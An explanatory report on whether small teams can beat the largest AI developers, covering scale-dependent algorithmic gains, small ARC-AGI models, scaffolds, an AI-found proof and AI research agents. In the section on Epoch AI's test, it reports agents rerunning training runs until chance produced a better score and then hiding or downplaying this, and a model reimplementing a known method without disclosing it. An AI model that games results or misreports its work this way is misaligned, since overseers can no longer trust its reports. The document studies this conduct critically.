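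Extended to the budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth 352-fold, the change in allocation 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Since gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, and on that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. (Gundlach and colleagues hold the old method's compute fixed rather than the new one's, which makes the exponent 1 − a/b. In the example above, the first gain would be 4.6-fold instead of 6.3-fold.)

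These totals are uncertain because they depend on extending the curves some 65,000-fold, from the largest runs, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual formula, to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²². Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way gives totals from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The share due to scale-dependent changes varies much less and stays above half in these tests. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM, which few people have tried to scale up. The estimate still falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, which other inventions or better data might explain.

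The gain from mixture of experts may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed it was twofold at every scale, based on earlier studies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two other studies that found the gain grows with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰, so the true size is uncertain. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works better at scale. No one has measured this cleanly, but it fits the results of Hu and colleagues, whose recipe worked far better on larger models.

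Better data might explain more of past progress than better algorithms do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes only a 3.7-fold gain. They measured scores on ten fairly easy tests, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one collection of text and so could not detect the benefit of a better one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that both explanations may be right and that earlier estimates largely ignored them.

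This is encouraging for small teams, because a server can run a 10¹⁹ FLOP test of a data filter in under an hour. But Patel and Han doubt that their result holds for large models, which are harmed less by poor text and need far more text overall. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but did harm at large scale. A small team could therefore discover a filter that improves every model it can afford to train but would make a frontier model worse.

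### What small tests reveal

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, divide inventions into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. From published results, they estimate the gains from three compute-dependent inventions: 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts and about 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others. The estimated gains from their compute-independent examples are much smaller, at about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation, which keeps the network's signals at a steady size, and rotary embeddings, which encode the order of tokens.

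They then tested several inventions on small copies of GPT-2, training each copy for 50,000 steps. Multi-query attention, one of the two compute-dependent methods they tested, saves memory when a model generates text.

| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50M parameters | Gain at 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
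| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows show the expected pattern, in which a method that hurts the smaller model has little net effect on the larger one. The last three rows fit the theory badly. A compute-independent gain should stay roughly constant as the model grows, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model only doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to tell whether it would keep falling.

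The figures for the larger model also seem to contain an error. Both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which means a gain above 1 by the paper's definition, but the paper lists gains below 1. Distinguishing compute-dependent inventions from others is useful, but these experiments don't establish which inventions are compute-dependent.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models would keep improving even if nobody could get more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing might slow algorithmic progress substantially. The two positions are compatible, since both teams find that the largest gains came from methods that work best at scale. Barnett's catalogue gives each invention equal weight, so it cannot show how much progress a cap on computing would prevent. If the half of the inventions that a cap would rule out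 contains most of the important ones, the cap would prevent far more than half of the progress.

The Transformer complicates that argument, because it was among the most valuable entries in the catalogue and among those that needed the least compute. Its advantage grew with scale, but it was already nearly eightfold in the smallest comparison that Gundlach and colleagues report, so a small team could have noticed it. With the allocation rule, however, Kaplan's team, at a leading developer, drew the wrong conclusion from experiments that were too small, and DeepMind needed about 10²³ FLOP to correct it, one of the largest totals in the catalogue. A team can notice such an improvement only if the tie point C₀ lies below the scale it can test. If C₀ lies above that scale, the team sees only that the new idea is worse, and has no reason to put more compute into it.

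A team can partly protect itself by training models of several sizes and looking at the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did. If a method's disadvantage shrinks steadily with size, the method may be worth testing on a larger model. But the trend has to be clear enough to extrapolate to much larger models, and for Muon, several competent studies still disagree about whether the gain is large, small or fading.

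Even when a small team finds such a method, a larger developer may benefit more from it. If C₀ is 10¹⁸ FLOP, a is 0.05 and b is 0.06, a team with 10²² FLOP gets a 6.3-fold gain, while a leader with 10²⁶ FLOP gets a 40-fold gain. The team makes real progress but falls further behind. The leader's loss above the floor was 37% lower than the team's before the invention, and it is 42% lower once both use the new method.

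If the leaders had stopped, they would not get the 40-fold gain, but the team would still get only 6.3-fold until it could afford more computing. Its progress on a fixed computing budget would probably be slower than the usual estimates, which come from a period when budgets were growing and scale-dependent methods produced larger gains each year. In Patel and Han's experiments, which held compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, recipes and data together improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, a team with a hundredth of the leaders' computing would need about ten years to reach the point where they stopped, compared with 4.2 years if progress were threefold a year. Ten years is likely too pessimistic for a team with thousands of chips, which could test ideas at far larger scales, and the estimate leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

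## Small teams that got ahead of the largest developers

Small teams have beaten developers that have far more computing power on particular tasks. Some trained a small model for one kind of puzzle, and others built a scaffold around a leading developer's model.

### Small models for one kind of puzzle

ARC-AGI is a test of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has two or three examples in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another, and the solver gets two attempts to apply the same rule to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. A second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 and is much harder for AI than the first.

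Sapient, a company in Singapore, introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. Guan Wang and eight colleagues described it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). HRM has 27 million parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than DeepSeek's R1, and was not pretrained on text. After training on about 1,000 puzzles, it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters and scored 44.6%. The paper's only author works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, which would cost under $600 at $2 per chip-hour.

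TRM runs one very small network many times to improve its answer to a puzzle. It keeps three lists of numbers, which stand for the puzzle (x), the current answer (y) and some working notes (z).

1. The network revises the notes six times, using the puzzle and the current answer: z ← f(x, y, z).
2. It revises the answer once, using the notes: y ← f(y, z).
3. It does steps 1 and 2 twice more.
4. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights, counting only the last of the three rounds.

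The model then starts another improvement step from its latest answer and notes, for up to 16 steps in all. The network has only two layers, but each step runs it 21 times, so the numbers pass through 42 layers per step and up to 672 in total. An ordinary network of that depth would need far more parameters, and with so few examples to learn from, it would probably memorise them. When Jolicoeur-Martineau tried four layers instead of two, accuracy on a set of very hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 79.5%.

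TRM beat several general models from large developers, but not the best ones:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Purpose-built scaffold on Grok 4 | 79.6% | 29.4% |

A preview of OpenAI's o3 had already reached 75% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, at about $200 a puzzle. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could match that score for 49 cents a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). So TRM never held the lead on ARC-AGI, and it soon lost much of its cost advantage.

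TRM beat the leading developers' models at Sudoku, where R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none of the hard puzzles. Ordinary Sudoku programs can solve these puzzles too, so TRM's achievement is learning to solve them from 1,000 examples. The version of TRM that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes in a second test. A version with a different network solved 85.3% of the mazes and 74.7% of the Sudokus.

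### What outside checks found

ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried HRM on puzzles it keeps offline. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The organisation called the first score impressive for such a small model but said the second did not show meaningful progress. Training and running HRM cost $1.48 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

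ARC Prize then changed HRM's parts one at a time. Sapient had credited HRM's results to its brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning network directs a fast working one. When ARC Prize replaced both networks with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, it scored within about five points of HRM without any tuning. The outer loop, in which the model feeds its answer back in and tries again, mattered far more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and eight passes doubled the single-pass score. The loop helped mostly during training. Training with it added over 15 points even when the model later had only one pass at each puzzle.

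HRM's training data included the worked examples from the 400 puzzles in the public test, though not the answers it had to produce. In another test, ARC Prize trained the model on only those puzzles, and it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when the training data included other puzzles. Most of the original score therefore came from learning the rules of those particular puzzles rather than from a general ability to find rules.

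When HRM answers a puzzle, its input is the new grid and an identification number, without the worked examples. It learned to associate each number with a rule during training, so it does not work on puzzles whose numbers it has not trained on. TRM has the same limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM's accuracy fell to zero when the number was blank or random. It also found that TRM reached most of its final accuracy after the first recursion, and that voting among answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added about 11 points.

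Small models of this kind also take more computation to run than their parameter counts suggest. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same layers saves parameters but not computation, and that each altered copy of a puzzle requires more computation.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's method is a real invention, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it won the competition's first prize for a paper. But the model poses little threat to the leading developers because it needs new training for every batch of puzzles.

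### Poetiq's scaffold

ARC-AGI suits scaffolds because each puzzle includes worked examples to test a rule against. Software can have a language model propose a rule, try it on the examples, and send any mistakes back to the model for another attempt. Poetiq, a start-up, built a scaffold of this general kind on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles at $30.57 a puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). The previous record was 45%, set by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at $77.16 a puzzle.

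Poetiq's lead did not last, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon passed the average human score without Poetiq's scaffold. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts that average at 53% or lower, so GPT-5.2 had roughly caught up. Poetiq then put its scaffold on GPT-5.2 and reported 75%, though on the public puzzles, where scores tend to be higher. The same thing had happened a few months earlier, when Gemini 3 Deep Think overtook a scaffold that had nearly doubled Grok 4's score. Scaffold builders can lead between two model releases, but each time they need the next model to regain the lead.

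Poetiq's result is also a lead on only one test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports an observer's doubt that the approach would transfer from ARC-AGI to practical problems. Most practical problems do not come with worked examples that software can check in a second.

### Physical Superintelligence's proof

Software can also check mathematical proofs, which are a more important kind of work. In November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since about 2008. The conjecture concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about a long random string of 0s and 1s while reading the string exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer needs to.

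Earlier work had turned this into a problem about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree of at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this small example:

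f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping bit 4 always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 1 changes f by 0.2, but only when bit 2 is 1, so its influence is 0.04 × ½, or 0.02. Bit 2 also has an influence of 0.02, and bit 3 has an influence of 0.01. To predict f, an ordinary computer should therefore read bit 4 first, then keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the unread bits have little influence.

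The conjecture is that, however long the string is, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree. PSI proved this, with an influence of at least about 1/d⁶ when the variance is constant. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one on most strings, using a number of reads that grows only as a power of T.

PSI found the proof with a research system it built, running a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the work. According to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, Turturean developed the system, AI wrote the first draft of the paper and the formal proof, and Turturean reviewed the paper.

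PSI may have succeeded where OpenAI had failed. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was surprised that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was missing from a large set of results that OpenAI had released in October, and guessed that OpenAI had tried it. Aaronson also did not know how much of the achievement was due to PSI's system and how much to Anthropic's model. Finding out would require giving the same model the same problem with a much simpler scaffold.

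The largest developers' results that month were at least as remarkable. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) lists Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem), and OpenAI's exact answer to how fast a computer can multiply large matrices. PSI was the first to prove one famous theorem, but it was using Anthropic's AI, so it did not have better AI than Anthropic.

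### If the leaders withdrew access

Poetiq could survive losing one supplier. It moved its scaffold from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2 without specially training the new model, so it could switch again as long as at least one leading developer still sold access to its models. PSI was more exposed, because only Anthropic could supply the unreleased model.

If every leading developer cut off both companies, they would have to use open-weight models. Poetiq has tried this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and The Decoder reports that it scored just over 40% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles for less than a cent per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on its own. A better open model would narrow the gap, and the best ones have trailed the leaders by about four months on average. Losing access would therefore probably set a scaffold builder back by months at first, and the gap would grow if the leaders kept improving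 their models for their own use.

If training halted, the leaders could keep selling their existing models, and scaffold builders could keep improving the software they build around those models. The Grok 4 example suggests that they could get substantial gains on some tasks, but it doesn't show how long the gains would continue without a new model.

### General-purpose models

None of these systems is a general-purpose model that outperformed all others, and the measurements of how far followers trail the leaders include no case of a small team taking the overall lead. The closest followers are large companies, and most of the small groups that trained reasoning models started from a bigger company's base model.

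This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small team with a promising general method has good reasons to raise money, buy chips or join a larger developer before its method reaches the frontier. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers pursuing alternatives to today's language models with budgets in the billions. If one of their teams took the lead, it would probably count as a large developer by then.

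A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a single server about 1,000 years, so a team with one server would need a method roughly a thousand times more efficient than the leaders' to take the lead. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, thinks such a method exists.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that at least one powerful learning method is still undiscovered, because nobody knows how the human cortex works. People invented farming, science and computers with one brain design, though evolution had not prepared it for any of them. The design must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building it fit in the genome. Byrnes believes the cortex is mostly responsible for these achievements, and he describes it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing.

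Byrnes thinks language models use a worse method than the brain's. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them no clear way to go beyond what people already know. A system that learned the way the brain does would work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go without studying human games.

Byrnes guesses that such a method could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. He puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²², which an eight-chip server could do in ten weeks. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train one.

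He also estimates that once the method does anything clearly relevant to general intelligence, another 0 to 30 person-years of work would take it well past human level, in two years at most. Discovering the method would come first, and he expects that to take perhaps 5 to 25 years. Until then, it would look like another obscure research topic with unimpressive demonstrations.

The brain is good evidence that a better learning method is possible, but much weaker evidence that a small team will be first to use one. Byrnes does not defend the figure of one graphics card in his essay, which relies on a disputed reading of neuroscience.

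### The replies from scaling

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an inefficient version of any new method would come first. Suppose the first version needs 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates the brain's lifetime total at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the first version would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and only a large developer could run it. Greenblatt expects that someone with a big cluster would get major results more than a year before anyone could do the same on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models and imitation of human text, which would make it useful even earlier.

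Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. Byrnes thinks the hard part is getting such a system to the level of a skilled human, and that going far beyond takes little extra work. Greenblatt estimated from the training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related system, that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computing. A team with one server could not easily make up that difference.

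Researchers have built several alternatives to the Transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, that match it without clearly beating it. Another commenter concluded from this that most gains come from scale. But all of these designs learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. Someone else replied that the limit they share may come from that whole approach, whereas Byrnes is proposing a different one.

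Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past improvements helped more at larger scale. This supports Greenblatt's side, since it suggests that large developers gain the most from a new method. Byrnes (2026) draws another lesson from the same work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected rule for dividing computing between parameters and data, the field has improved the core learning method less than tenfold since 2018.

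His cross-check is nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that the drop might break down like this:

600 ≈ 6 (cheaper chips) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (faster software) × 8 (better data)

If this is right, researchers get close to the best version of an idea fairly soon after they find it. A leader's thousands of extra experiments would add little, and a small team that found the right idea could keep most of its advantage. Byrnes admits that the breakdown is rough and that the analogy with a future method is not strong evidence. Greenblatt objects that the basic ideas behind language models would also fit in a 30-page guide, yet turning them into today's models took years of research.

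In 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models would remain an everyday research tool, like a search engine, and used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved for a long time despite having an elegant answer. The 2026 proofs undercut that part of his argument by showing that language models can go well beyond what people already know, at least where a program can check the result. The proofs don't rule out a cheaper method, but they make it less likely that surpassing human ability requires one.

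A new method might also be closer to today's models than Byrnes expects. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the history of AI as a family tree, where the next method could branch off from a recent point or a much older one. Reasoning models branched off from chatbots only in 2024, and the leading developers built them first. If the next branch is as recent, those developers' chips, data and experience would still be useful, but if it goes back to the 1960s, much of that advantage could disappear.

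### How to tell the two views apart

The clearest evidence would be a model that a small team trained from scratch on a few chips, without a leading developer's weights or outputs, and that could learn many unrelated tasks. If it matched language models that took thousands of times as much computing, Byrnes would be right about the most important point. HRM and TRM are small enough and take little enough computing, but they aren't general enough. If the first useful version of a new method needed a large cluster, and later versions needed steadily less computing, that would support Greenblatt.

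Researchers might get an earlier sign by training a new method at several sizes on a broad mix of tasks and comparing its scaling curve with the Transformer's. Another near-tie would support the view that performance comes mostly from scale, at least if the new method did not depend on imitating text. A large advantage at the smallest sizes would be a reason to take Byrnes's estimate of the computing required seriously.

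Years without such a result would be weaker evidence, because Byrnes expects the method to look unimpressive until two years or less before it surpasses people. This makes his view hard to refute in advance. It also gives little help in judging which obscure project to worry about.

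## Whether AI research agents let small teams invent as well as copy

A small team can rent AI research agents to do some of its research. These are language models running in software that lets them read papers, write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, often for days at a time. Agents supply the skilled labour that small teams lack, but not the computing power for experiments.

AI agents cost much less than human experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave experts and AI models the same research problems, with up to 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary. The best model's attempt cost $282, including at most $100 for the chip. An eight-chip server could run about 1,750 such attempts a year, which would cost about $16 million with experts and about $500,000 with agents.

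But agents don't let a team run experiments that are too big for its server. OpenRSI, a project that turns open model-building efforts into tests for agents, lists sample tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. A single run would occupy the server for one to three and a half months. A team with 2,000 chips could finish the largest in under half a day.

### Copying, with and without the answer

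Some copying tests only require an agent to rerun existing work. In CORE-Bench, one of the benchmarks listed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the agent must reproduce a published study's results from its code and data. Agents may not need a leading lab's model to replicate research. Inherent, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, said in August that its agent replicated research papers better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agent runs on a model with only 27 billion parameters, according to SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026).

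Rebuilding a method from its description is harder. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), allows a rough comparison between rebuilding a method and inventing one. Epoch AI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new method for the later stage of training, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

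Fable 5's method brought no improvement over the existing one, and Sol's achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. That figure is based on scores after similar amounts of training time, because Sol's method slowed training. A more generous assessment puts it at 35%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by reimplementing part of SDPO without saying so. Another, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text and ran it again. None of these attempts matched the original score.

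Knowing the answer therefore helped at least one model but did not make copying reliable. Human teams also have trouble copying results, as ByteDance's did when it first tried to match DeepSeek's with plain GRPO.

The agents in Epoch AI's test also exaggerated their success. Both Sol and Fable 5 reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their reasoning shows they recognised the problem. Such reruns can make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A small team would have to check such results carefully, which would use up some of the expert time the agents save.

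### Open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for its own model use and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

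They rejected both, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but people had to fix only one technical fault, which was in the scaffold itself.

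Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so a poor scaffold probably wasn't the main cause.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a similar weakness. It compared more than 90,000 agent proposals with what human researchers in the same fields later published. Agents were better at finding the directions researchers pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. This comparison measures agreement with other researchers, though, so a good idea that nobody else had would score badly.

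The agents in these studies worked mostly alone, whereas a small team could read the results and change the plan. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human graders made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when a person might have started again. Agents that fail as independent researchers could still be very useful to a team that has good judgment but too few people.

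### Experiments with a clear score

In *TasteVal*, agents did much better. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well a model designs experiments, separately from how well it writes code, so they split the work between two agents:

1. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words.
2. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code and runs it on one H100. The Coder is always Opus 4.8.
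3. The Researcher reads the results and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

The eight tasks included choosing pretraining data and training small language models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same Coder and the same limits. They compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task, using

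compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score / chip time the model needed to reach it

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert finished at that score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting better at matching an expert's result efficiently, but they are improving more slowly at surpassing it, which is the ability a team needs to advance the frontier.

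Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Many combined known methods, and some modified one. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this result doesn't show that people are more original than agents. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something new.

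Other tests with a clear score give similar results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

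Agents have also improved code for chips. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes a system that made one part of AlphaFold run over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task called its approach "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". By contrast, people working on the small-model speed contests described earlier developed Muon.

Agents do worse when they must find their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring program in a variant of four TasteVal tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been given the scoring program. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* benchmark, agents had 12 hours and H100 chips to develop their own experiments and measures for 25 research challenges, and all five models fell below the target.

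### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Raise a known score | 40 H100-hours | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | Reduce a measurable fault | About 30 minutes of training per method | Beat 28 researchers |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | 3,000 GPU-hours | Sol: 15% of a human method's gain; Fable 5: no improvement |
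| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question | Hundreds of GPU-hours | Both papers rejected |

Lack of compute does not explain the failures. At the speed assumed earlier, 3,000 GPU-hours is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is more than the original experiments used for half of the inventions in Barnett's catalogue, and the agents that did best had far less compute than that.

The models differ too. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, whose TasteVal multiplier was only 0.84, so it was no better than the experts even on tasks with a clear score. But newer models might also have failed. Fable 5.1 had a TasteVal multiplier of about 1.7 and still gave up on SDPO, a method it appeared to know.

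The human standard also varies between studies. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had the same 40 hours of chip time as the models. Epoch AI compared its agents with a finished, publishable method, and the researchers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had spent months on their questions. Most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably also fail to invent something as good as SDPO. Testing whether agents invent less well than people would require giving both the same problem and the same resources.

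How much an agent's judgment matters depends on the kind of task. When a program can score attempts quickly, the agent can try many ideas and keep the best, so weak judgment does little harm. When an experiment is noisy or there is no score, the agent has to decide whether a bad result means a bad idea or a bad test. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a TasteVal experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, whereas the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment.

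Agents should therefore help a small team most with reproducing a recipe, tuning it and combining known methods, each of which can lower the cost of training. There is much less evidence that agents can invent an architecture as important as the Transformer.

### Leaders gain too

The most detailed evidence on people working with agents comes from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

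That estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which growth was 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it.

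Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. If Anthropic is right, followers lack methods that would help them.

Anthropic has its own warning threshold for research acceleration. In its August risk report, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just under 2 and describing a higher factor as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*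 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR and Anthropic measured slightly different things. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace, while Anthropic's compares research with AI to research without it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. Its progress with AI would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without it, which is below the threshold.

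Simpler measures, such as lines of code, are easy to misread. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagree.

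Leading labs also use agents that nobody else can buy access to. Anthropic tests each new model internally on how much it can speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not yet released.

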